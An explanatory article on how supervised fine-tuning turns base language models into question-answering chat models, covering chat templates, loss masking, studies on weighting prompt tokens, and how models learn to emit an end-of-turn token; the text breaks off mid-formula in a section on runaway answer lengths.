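# How supervised fine-tuning turns a text-continuing language model into one that answers questions, and what its loss does and does not teach

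## What a base model does with a question, and the training stages that follow

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, most of them from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user types. It may continue a question with more questions, but it sometimes answers, since the web is full of questions with answers under them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of the same kind on a far smaller set of prompts with written responses. Traditionally, this stage makes a model answer and then stop. Developers now often mix instructions and answers into earlier training, so the boundary between a base model and a fine-tuned one has blurred.

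Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and went on to John McCain, an executive order, a deadline for internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, wrote "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but the chat model treated the unfinished sentence as a question, while the base model kept extending the text into other topics.

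The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a newer example, Ministral 3 8B Base, which Mistral AI released in December 2025. Given "List three causes of World War I.", the model produced text like that of a homework-help website, with user names and ID numbers, timestamps from November 2013, and a heading for one answer. The printed output contains no cause of the war, although an answer would come next on such a page. The Instruct version writes replies with bold type, headings and numbered lists. The comparison is imperfect because the university ran the Instruct model with its chat template (the fixed markers that set off each speaker's turn) and the base model on raw text.

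### Why more questions can be the right prediction

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, so "jumps" may be one token or two, "jump" and "s". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives an example with 32,000. In that example, the last layer of the network outputs 32,000 numbers, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this procedure formally.

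Picking a token can mean always taking the most probable one, or sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The Ministral outputs were produced at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to always taking the most probable token. Base models often fall into loops at such settings, because once a text has repeated a phrase a few times, another repetition is the most probable continuation. The University of New Mexico found its base model cycling through variations on the same question.

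Training sets the probabilities. Write the tokens of a document as $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(32,000), or about 10.37, at every position. The formula does not measure whether a continuation is useful.

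In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of its base model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares the two models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's reply, quoted in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

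The guess is a good one on such a page. Patel points out that training data may contain lists of questions, and a line that reads like an exercise often sits among other exercises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 web pages contain the moon-landing line, and that 70 continue with another exercise, 20 with an answer and 10 with something else. A model whose probabilities match those shares (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) has the lowest possible average loss on that choice, about 0.80. A model that put 0.9 on an answer and 0.05 on each alternative would average about 2.42, so it would be a much worse predictor of web text. Sampling from the better predictor would still give an answer in about one run out of five.

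Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, sort what base models do with an instruction into four behaviours:

- repeating the question;
- creating extra questions;
- adding context related to the question;
- answering it, but in a way people do not like, for instance incoherently or with little useful information.

GPT-3's list of exercises is an example of the second, and Llama's drift from Bush to plant breeders is closest to the third. The fourth is a different kind of problem because the model has answered, and the complaint is about the answer's quality. Stopping a model from asking more questions is a separate task from making its answers good, and how much SFT does of each is an open question.

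A base model's tendency to answer questions comes from pretraining. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) note in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that many websites just list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to training data for question answering, and that a model may learn the question-and-answer format from web forums. They offer this as a hypothesis about why base models can do tasks nobody trained them on. It also explains why careful wording helps. A user who wants an essay can type "This is a 1000 word essay on..." and let the model continue. As Patel remarks, almost any request can take that form, but users would have to change their habits, and chat models became popular because people could simply ask.

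### The stages of training

The first stage, pretraining, trains the model on trillions of tokens of websites, books, code, scientific papers and forum discussions, using the sum above as its loss. Even early base models had conversations in their pretraining data. For example, LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue data and Wikipedia.

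Midtraining is a late phase of pretraining in which the developer keeps the same loss but narrows the data to higher-quality text, which now often includes questions with answers. Lambert counts it among the techniques of post-training, the usual name for everything after the main pretraining run, while others treat it as the last part of pretraining. A "base model" released today may therefore have been trained on a good deal of instruction data, so tests of such a model are weaker evidence about the effects of training on web text alone than they would have been in 2020.

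SFT trains the model on prompts paired with responses written by people or other models. It keeps the next-token loss but usually counts it only on the response tokens. Patel says SFT differs from pretraining only in its dataset, which is much smaller and of higher quality. Lambert describes it as the step from a model that completes text to one that works in a question-and-answer format. Every example has that format, and the markers around the prompt come to signal that an answer follows.

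Preference tuning uses prompts with two or more responses and a judgement about which is better. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the model directly on these comparisons. Others first train a reward model, a second network that predicts the judgements and gives any response a score. In both cases the judgements compare whole responses, and the model gets negative examples, which SFT doesn't provide.

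In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The data is therefore mostly prompts and a way to score responses. When the score comes from a reward model trained on human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is both preference tuning and RL. When a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, the method is usually called RL with verifiable rewards.

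These later stages used to be very small. OpenAI reported that the whole InstructGPT procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and concluded that tuning mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The share has since grown. Lambert puts the RL training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, at 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and expects the share to keep growing. The "unlocking" explanation was reasonable for the light tuning of 2022, but it may not apply to models trained with heavy RL.

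### From FLAN to InstructGPT

The idea of tuning a model on instructions took shape in 2021, before anyone was trying to build today's kind of chatbot. Researchers wanted models to perform better zero-shot, that is, without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 did well on many tasks when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot) and much worse without them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suggested that a bare instruction may look too little like the text in pretraining.

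To fix this, they took 62 existing datasets for language tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that phrase the task as a plain English instruction. They fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on the mixture to produce FLAN. To test generalization, they grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left each cluster out of fine-tuning entirely before testing on it. A model tested on translation, for example, had seen no translation data in fine-tuning. With the best template for each task, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

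The translation scores distinguish what the base model could do from what it did when asked. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher scores are better.

| Translation task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
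| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |

Except when translating into Romanian, the model tuned on instructions for other tasks translated about as well as the untuned model did with a few solved examples in its prompt. The untuned model already had most of the ability to translate, but a request without examples failed to bring it out.

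Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. Models tuned on bare inputs and outputs, or on inputs labelled only with the dataset's name, did substantially worse on unseen tasks. Tuning helped little when a task already had the form of text to continue, such as finishing a sentence, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. That fits the account above, because these tasks call for what the base model already does. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse, perhaps because the forty or so training tasks used up a small network's capacity.

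A month later, Sanh and colleagues introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Through an open call, 36 contributors from 24 institutions helped build a public collection of 2,073 prompts, deliberately varied in style, for 177 datasets. T0 outperformed its base model on every unseen dataset tested, and it matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11. The benefit therefore did not require a model of FLAN's scale. More prompts per dataset also made the model less sensitive to wording. For multiple-choice tasks, however, the researchers scored T0 by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the listed options. A model can do well on that measure without ever writing out an answer and stopping.

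Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed the data for InstructGPT, the model they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write the responses they would want from a model, using prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI and some that the contractors wrote themselves. The contractors had to write the first prompts because users of plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. The team used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, then rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and 31,000 further prompts for RL.

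The contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These InstructGPT models had gone through all three training steps, so the results do not measure the effect of SFT alone.

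Another comparison in the same work better isolates the choice of data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the FLAN collection and another on T0, then had people compare their outputs with those of GPT-3 after SFT on the contractors' demonstrations. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%, where 50% would be a tie. All three models had learned from written responses to instructions. But classification and questions about a supplied text, the main tasks in the academic datasets, made up only about 6% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half.

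## What the fine-tuning loss computes on a dialogue

Each InstructGPT demonstration paired a prompt with the answer a contractor wrote for it. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so SFT starts by joining each pair into one sequence. The training software then marks which tokens count in the loss, computes the probability the model gives to each of them, and changes the network's parameters to raise those probabilities. A short example is a dialogue in which the user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the written answer is "Paris."

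### From messages to tokens

The chat template is a small program, stored with the model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), that joins a list of messages, each with a role. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the SFT chapter in the online version of Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, describes three traditional roles. The system role holds the developer's instructions, such as the date or a writing style. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages come from the model.

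The chapter's example template derives from ChatML, an early format from OpenAI. The template formats each message as a start-of-turn marker, the role name, a newline, the text, an end-of-turn token and another newline. With no system message, the question about France becomes the sequence below. Real tokenizers may split it slightly differently.

| Position | Token | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
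| 1 | marker that opens a turn | no |
| 2 | "user" | no |
| 3 | newline | no |
| 4 | "What" | no |
| 5 | "is" | no |
| 6 | "the" | no |
| 7 | "capital" | no |
| 8 | "of" | no |
| 9 | "France" | no |
| 10 | "?" | no |
| 11 | end-of-turn token | no |
| 12 | newline | no |
| 13 | marker that opens a turn | no |
| 14 | "assistant" | no |
| 15 | newline | no |
| 16 | "Paris" | **yes** |
| 17 | "." | **yes** |
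| 18 | end-of-turn token | **yes** |
| 19 | newline | no |

When someone uses the finished model, the template produces positions 1 to 15 and the model generates the rest, stopping when it produces an end-of-turn token. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that both chat models and base models only continue a sequence of tokens. After SFT, the model still does this, but the text it continues has a fixed format and ends where the assistant's turn begins.

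The format has to be the same in training and in use. For example, some tokenizers add special tokens to text that already has them from the template, and Hugging Face warns that the duplicates can hurt performance. Model families also use different formats. Zephyr's template ends the system and user turns with an end-of-sequence token, while Tülu's puts a closing token after the assistant's message but not after the user's.

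Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a marker opens the working. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) compares several templates for these models. The templates for GLM-Z1-9B and Qwen3-32B leave the model to write the marker, while the others supply it. If the template supplies the marker, it is part of the prompt and the model never has to predict it. Otherwise it is the first token of the response, and the model has to learn to predict it like any other token.

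### Which tokens count

The loss mask is a list with a one or a zero for each token in the sequence. Only the tokens with a one count in the loss. In the example, these are the tokens at positions 16, 17 and 18.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which applies SFT to Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, describes a simple way to build the mask. The software applies the template to everything before the answer, including the opening of the assistant's turn, and counts the resulting tokens (15 in this example). It labels those positions −100, which means "ignore", and every later position keeps its own token as the target. Example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead finds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and computes the loss on the tokens after it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option that finds the assistant's text from extra keywords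 in the template. That option is off by default, so a particular model may not have learned from responses only.

Splitting the sequence after position 15 would also count the final newline in the loss, unless the software removed it. This is harmless, because generation stops at the end-of-turn token before the newline. Masking the assistant's end-of-turn token would be more serious, because it would remove the direct training signal for stopping. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, mask both the user's instructions and "control tokens" when they train their Polish model. Such a mask would remove that signal if its control tokens included the assistant's end-of-turn token.

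The mask excludes the question from the loss, but the model still processes it. Attention lets the network use what it computed at earlier positions when it works on a later one. The probability of "Paris" at position 16 therefore depends on "France" at position 9, and would be different if the user had asked about Italy. The training signal also passes back through attention, so an error in predicting "Paris" changes the parameters that processed "France", even though the loss doesn't include the prediction of "France" itself.

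Training on responses alone also affects how well the model predicts prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) measured the average log-probability of prompts and responses before and after ordinary SFT. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the log-probability of responses barely changed, while that of prompts fell. The mask leaves prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model's predictions of them can drift during training.

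Developers can also mask part of a response. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trained models on responses containing an answer and a justification for it. One version of the loss counted both, and another counted only the justification. Masking the answer raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Each figure averages only three runs, but the result illustrates how much a model can learn from a sequence without direct training on the answer.

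### Predicting a written answer

At each position, the model predicts the next token. The prediction for "Paris" therefore comes from position 15, the newline after "assistant", and the one for the full stop comes from position 16.

Suppose that at position 15 the model's most probable next token is "The", the start of "The capital of France is", but the next token in the written answer is "Paris". During generation, the software might pick "The" and continue from there. During SFT, it instead records the probability of "Paris" and computes the next prediction as though the model had produced it. This is teacher forcing, in which every prediction is based on the written text up to that point.

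Teacher forcing makes training efficient. The whole answer is available in advance, so the network can process all 19 positions in one pass, with a causal mask preventing each position from using later ones, whereas generating the same answer takes one step per token. But under teacher forcing the model never continues from its own output, including its mistakes.

### The loss and its gradient

Write the tokens of the sequence as $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the mask as $m_1, \dots, m_T$. The loss is

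$$L = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}.$$

The numerator adds up the log-probabilities of the counted tokens, and the denominator is the number of those tokens. Setting every $m_t$ to 1 gives the pretraining loss, averaged per token, so SFT changes only the data and the mask. The loss has no separate term for helpfulness, correctness, or answering instead of asking another question.

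Developers change some training settings for SFT. The RLHF Book gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model. Its peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, thirty times smaller, and its SFT batches were smaller too. These settings affect how far and how smoothly training changes the model's weights, but not which predictions lower the loss.

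The gradient is the list of slopes that training follows downhill. At each position the network outputs a score $z_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the written token is $y$, its loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

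$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_y - 1 & \text{if } k = y, \\ p_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss has a negative slope with respect to the written token's logit and a positive slope with respect to every other logit, and these slopes sum to zero. A gradient descent step therefore raises the written token's logit and lowers the others, with the most probable of them falling the most.

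The calculation below uses invented probabilities for each token of the answer "Paris." and its end-of-turn token. The end-of-turn token's probability is tiny because the example assumes that the token was rare or absent in the base model's pretraining data.

| Written token | Probability | Loss | Share of loss | Slope for its logit | Share of summed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 10% | −0.95 | 40% |
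| "." | 0.6 | 0.51 | 2% | −0.40 | 17% |
| end-of-turn token | $10^{-11}$ | 25.33 | 88% | −1.00 | 43% |

The three losses add up to 28.84, or 9.61 per token. The end-of-turn token accounts for 88% of that total but only about 43% of the summed gradient on the target logits, hardly more than "Paris". The loss grows without limit as the target token's probability approaches zero, while the gradient on its logit never goes beyond −1. A falling loss early in SFT can therefore be misleading, since most of the fall may come from one or two tokens to which the base model assigned almost no probability.

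The loss pushes strongly on an improbable token for longer than on a probable one. To go from a probability of $10^{-11}$ to one half, the end-of-turn token's logit has to gain about 25.3 on the combined alternatives. Over the first 20.7 of that gain, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit stays between −1 and −0.99. The full stop's logit needs to gain only about 2.5 to go from a probability of 0.6 to 0.95, and the push on it weakens along the way. These slopes are for the logits, and the change in the parameters also depends on the network's internal state at each position and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates.

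The slopes for the other tokens explain how SFT can discourage extra questions without any example of a bad response. Suppose that at position 15 the base model gives probability 0.4 to "What", which would start another question, and 0.3 to "The". The slopes for those logits are +0.4 and +0.3, so the update makes both tokens less probable because the contractor wrote a different one. Lowering "What" is helpful, but "The" could have begun a good answer.

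### Longer dialogues and longer answers

The RLHF Book describes two common ways to mask a dialogue with several turns. Developers can include every assistant turn in the loss and mask only the user's messages, or they can include only the last assistant turn and mask everything before it.

The chapter's example dialogue, about how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, shows why it matters which assistant turns count toward the loss. The assistant replies "Oh just 6." and the user asks whether it is sure. Suppose the assistant's next message corrects the mistake. Counting every assistant turn would train the model to give both the silly answer and the correction, while counting only the last turn would train it to give the correction, with the silly answer as context.

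Developers who mask all but the last turn can still train on the earlier replies by splitting the dialogue. A conversation with four assistant replies becomes four training sequences, each ending at a different reply. Before averaging, these four sequences have the same loss terms as one sequence that counts all four replies, because each prediction depends only on earlier text. The single sequence takes less computation, since the model processes the opening messages once instead of four times.

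Chatterjee and colleagues write the conventional SFT loss as a sum over all response tokens in the dataset, divided by the number of those tokens. Every token has equal weight, so long answers have more weight than short ones. If a batch contains the three-token answer "Paris." and a 300-token essay, the short answer gets 3/303 of the weight, or about 1%. Averaging within each answer first would give each answer half the weight, and a token in "Paris." would then weigh 100 times as much as a token in the essay.

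Answer length also affects how much of the loss comes from end-of-turn tokens, since each answer has exactly one. In the batch above, two of the 303 counted tokens teach the model to stop. If every answer were 300 tokens long, only one in 300 would. The loss can still push the end-of-turn token's probability up strongly while it is low, as the example showed, but a dataset of long answers contains few examples of stopping relative to its amount of text.

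Developers have tried adjusting how much each written answer matters in training. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, sum the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, which they found more effective. A batch with more response tokens then produces a larger loss. Ociepa and colleagues scale the learning rate by the square root of the number of tokens in the batch, relative to a baseline, so a batch with four times as many tokens as the baseline gets twice the learning rate. They also multiply each example's loss by a quality rating between 0 and 1. With all of these adjustments, the model is still learning to predict the written answers.

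### Whether prompt tokens should count

The usual argument for masking prompts, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that the model should learn to write responses, and that training it to predict the user's question wastes part of the gradient and may lead it to memorise prompts. The argument against masking is that prompts are also useful text. If a dataset has long prompts and very short answers, computing the loss on the answers alone leaves the model with few tokens to learn from, and it can easily memorise them.

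Developers can also give prompt tokens a weight between 0, which masks them, and 1, which counts them like response tokens. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had such a setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. OpenAI had described it as a way to stabilise training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no published test of that claim and ran their own.

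One study fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B on three datasets, using ten weights between 0 and 1 for the prompt tokens in the loss, and tested each of the 60 resulting models on thirteen benchmarks. The weight had no significant effect for the two datasets whose responses were several times longer than their prompts. For the third, whose responses averaged 8% of the prompt's length, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, and a statistical fit put the best value at about 0.24.

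That value is a compromise, because the best weight differed widely between benchmarks. On four benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, weights between 0.01 and 0.1 worked best but improved performance by less than two percentage points. On two benchmarks of long answers, performance kept rising until the weight was almost 1, and improved by around twenty points. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit of small weights to keeping the parameters closer to those of the base model, and that of large weights to reducing memorisation of the training answers. Small non-zero weights made the training loss fluctuate more, so stability doesn't explain the benefit.

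The twenty points may have another explanation, which is how they made the short-answer dataset. They reversed ordinary examples with long answers, so that the prompt contained an AI's answer and the model had to produce the question that led to it. Counting this dataset's prompt tokens in the loss therefore trained the model to predict full-length AI answers, so it is not surprising that this helped on benchmarks that ask for them. Users' prompts don't typically contain such text, so the result may not carry over to ordinary chat data. Each setting also had only one run.

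In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared a weight of 0 on prompt tokens with a weight of 1, leaving the template's own tokens out of the loss. They found that counting prompts helped most when prompts were long relative to responses, or when there were few training examples. One of their measures was the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's response to one from an older OpenAI model.

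The results for Llama 2 7B on three of their seven main datasets show how much the effect varies:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, prompts masked | Win rate, prompts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.54% | 30.77% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06% | 32.94% |

Less MMLU Chat has long prompts and short answers, and its win rate more than doubled, though from a very low start. LIMA, a set of carefully chosen examples, showed no improvement on this measure, even though it has the fewest examples. The average score on 18 conventional language tasks rose with all seven datasets, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

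Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, or learning the training examples less closely. After training on LIMA, the model whose loss included the prompts had a higher loss on the training responses than the model trained with loss on the responses alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). The explanation fits the datasets with brief answers well but LIMA's win rate less well, since overfitting clearly fell there and the judge did not rate the answers as better.

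In the LIMA results, the untuned Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 0.01%, and SFT raised it to about 33% whether or not the loss included the prompts. A model can therefore learn to answer without prompt masking. Both versions trained on the written responses, and that was enough to produce almost the whole change.

Results from mathematics are mixed. Ogundepo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through SFT, on 30,000 problems in nine African languages. Average accuracy on the five languages tested was 29.7% with prompts masked from the loss and 31.8% with prompts included. They suggest that training on the prompts helped the model learn the languages. But the test had 250 questions per language, so the average gap is about five questions per language, and masking did slightly better in Igbo and Hausa and clearly better in English.

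Chatterjee and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, varying the weights on both prompt and response tokens. They tried 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for each weight, which gives 35 pairs after excluding the one where both are zero. Using every pair with five models and three datasets produced 525 fine-tuned models, which they scored on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. For each combination of model and dataset, they compared the best pair with ordinary SFT, which weights prompt tokens 0 and response tokens 1. The best pair scored 6.55% higher on average, in relative terms.

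They picked the best pair of weights using the same five-benchmark average that they then used to measure the gain, and they describe no separate data for that choice. The 6.55% is therefore too high as an estimate of what a developer would gain. Ordinary SFT is one of the 35 candidates, so the measured gain can never be negative. Even if the weights made no difference and the 35 scores varied only by chance, the best score would look like an improvement. With a standard deviation of half a point, for instance, it would be about one point above a typical run.

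Chance alone probably can't explain the largest gains. Six of the fifteen combinations improved by between 10% and just over 20%, while the other nine improved by less than 5%. Mistral 7B's score after training on the AlpacaCleaned dataset rose from 53.24 to 64.02 with a weight of 0.6 on prompts and 0.4 on responses. Repeating such runs would show whether the weights caused the difference or the ordinary run happened to go badly.

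Chatterjee and colleagues later put their models through DPO, a form of preference tuning, and tested them again. The gain over ordinary SFT followed by DPO was 8.01% when they chose the best weights afresh after DPO, and 2.44% when they kept the weights that had been best before it. The smaller figure is a more cautious estimate because its weights were fixed before the new models existed, although the benchmarks were the same.

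They also argue that ignoring prompts is a poor choice because the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. That is 57%, but picking at random would have given 86%, because 30 of the 35 pairs of prompt and response weights they tried have a prompt weight above zero. Masking the prompt, the conventional choice, looks rather good by this count, since it won in the other 32 cases, about three times as often as chance would predict.

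Results for lower response weights also need careful interpretation. When the prompt weight is zero, reducing the response weight just multiplies the whole loss by a constant. Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice for fine-tuning, adjust for the overall size of the gradient, so this change should make very little difference. Yet the best pair of weights for Mistral 7B on the Tülu dataset had a zero prompt weight and a reduced response weight, and it scored 1.57% above ordinary SFT. Several of the smaller gains are about that size.

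The studies also disagree about when prompt tokens are useful. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, and Shi and colleagues, found a benefit with short responses, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues report that datasets with relatively long responses favoured higher prompt weights. Their correlation of 0.5 rests on only three datasets, and 0.5 is the lowest positive value this kind of correlation can take with three points. The evidence for a benefit with short responses is stronger, though far from settled. Masking the prompt is a reasonable default for chat data with full-length answers, and a developer with brief answers could test a few prompt weights on held-out data. Anyone comparing datasets can take a precaution from *MathShikkha* (2026), which uses the same mask for training on bare answers and on worked solutions so that the effect of the mask isn't mixed with the effect of the data.

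The grid also included models with a response weight of zero, so their loss counted only prompt tokens. With the large Tülu dataset, these models improved on their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, the improvement appeared mainly on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. So training a model only to predict prompts can make it better at following some instructions.

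## How the model learns to end its turn

In the dialogue about the capital of France, the last token that needs to count in the loss is the end-of-turn token after "Paris." For the finished model's reply to end there, the model has to give that token a high probability, and the software that runs the model has to halt when the token comes up. SFT changes only the probability. The software halts if the token is in its stop set, a list of tokens that developers usually keep in a configuration file beside the model's weights.

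The network itself never halts. After any token, including an end-of-turn token, it can compute probabilities for another one.

### How the ending probability sets the length of an answer

Call the stop set $S$. The chance that generation ends at a given point is the total probability of the tokens in that set:

$$q = \sum_{e \in S} p(e \mid \text{text so far}).$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an answer can end only after a full sentence and that $q$ is the same after every sentence. The answer then has exactly $n$ sentences with probability $(1-q)^{n-1}q$, and its expected length is

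$$E[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n(1-q)^{n-1}q = \frac{1}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.02$, the average answer has 50 sentences, and about 36% of answers are longer than that. With $q = 0.95$, the average is about 1.05 sentences. If the first sentence already answers the question, as "Paris." does, the first model adds an average of 49 unnecessary sentences per answer, and the second adds about one for every nineteen answers. This difference can occur even if both models have learned the same facts about France.

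The formula also shows why the two parts of stopping can fail separately. If a model assigns probability 0.95 to an ending token that is missing from the stop set, that probability adds nothing to $q$. Adding a token to the stop set raises $q$ only by the probability the model already assigns to that token.

SFT teaches a real model to vary $q$, the probability of the end-of-turn token, from one position to the next. In a written answer of 300 tokens, counting the end-of-turn token, that token is the right prediction only at the last position. The update there raises the token's logit, and the updates at the other 299 positions lower it. If the network couldn't tell the positions apart, it would get the lowest loss by giving the token a probability of 1/300 everywhere. It can get a much lower loss by using the text so far to keep the probability near zero inside the answer and high at the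 end.

Where an answer ends also depends on how the software picks tokens. If the ending token has a probability of 0.4 and another token has 0.5, sampling ends the answer there in two runs out of five, while always taking the most probable token never ends it there.

### Base models already have an ending token

Pretraining data is a series of documents with an end-of-document token between them. A base model learns to predict that token where documents end, so it can stop. But documents often continue after an answer ends. A homework page continues with other users' replies, and a list of exercises continues with the next exercise.

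Chat formats usually add an end-of-turn token separate from the end-of-document token, because in pretraining the text that follows an end-of-document token is usually about something else. In a chat, the user's next message may refer back to the answer, so the model has to keep using what came before the end-of-turn token.

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat models from three families. It recorded which stop tokens each model's configuration listed and measured which ending token each model favoured.

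| Family | Stop set of base model | Stop set of chat model | Token the base model favours | Token the chat model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | endoftext | im_end, endoftext | endoftext | im_end |
| Llama 3.2 | end_of_text | end_of_text, eom_id, eot_id | end_of_text | eot_id |
| Gemma 3 | eos, end_of_turn | eos, end_of_turn | eos | end_of_turn |

The Gemma models have identical sets of stop tokens but tend to end their text with different ones. A configuration file therefore shows which tokens make the software stop, but not which one the model has learned to end with.

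Yang and colleagues had a base model answer mathematics problems and computed the probabilities of the ending tokens at the last position of each response. Early in their training run, Qwen3 1.7B Base gave a probability of about 0.8 to endoftext, but only about $10^{-11}$ to im_end, the ending token that the chat model uses.

The measurement shows which token has the probability at the last position of a response, but the 0.8 does not mean that the base model stops promptly. The model has often just picked an ending token at that position, so a high probability is expected there. The measurement also doesn't show that SFT alone caused the switch, because the chat models went through other training as well. In K2-Horizon, a model with published checkpoints from several stages, most of the switch came before SFT.

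At such a position, the written token is im_end, and the SFT update raises its logit as in the France example. The slope for endoftext, the old ending token, is +0.8, so the same update lowers its logit more than any other token's.

If each logit moved independently, endoftext would lose much of its probability long before im_end became likely. A model partway through training could then be worse at stopping than the base model. But logits depend on shared parameters, so the switch from endoftext to im_end may be faster and smoother than this suggests.

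### Why a larger stop set did not prevent runaway answers

Yang and colleagues made these measurements while investigating a fault in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The students were base models and the teachers were chat models. During training the responses grew longer, and many reached the limit of 7,168 tokens.

Often the student had solved the problem early. On one test problem about two cyclists riding towards each other, it first gave the correct answer after 462 tokens and then produced 7,730 more. On another, it repeated 704 times a block containing its final answer.

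The score for a picked token $y$ is

$$A = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y),$$

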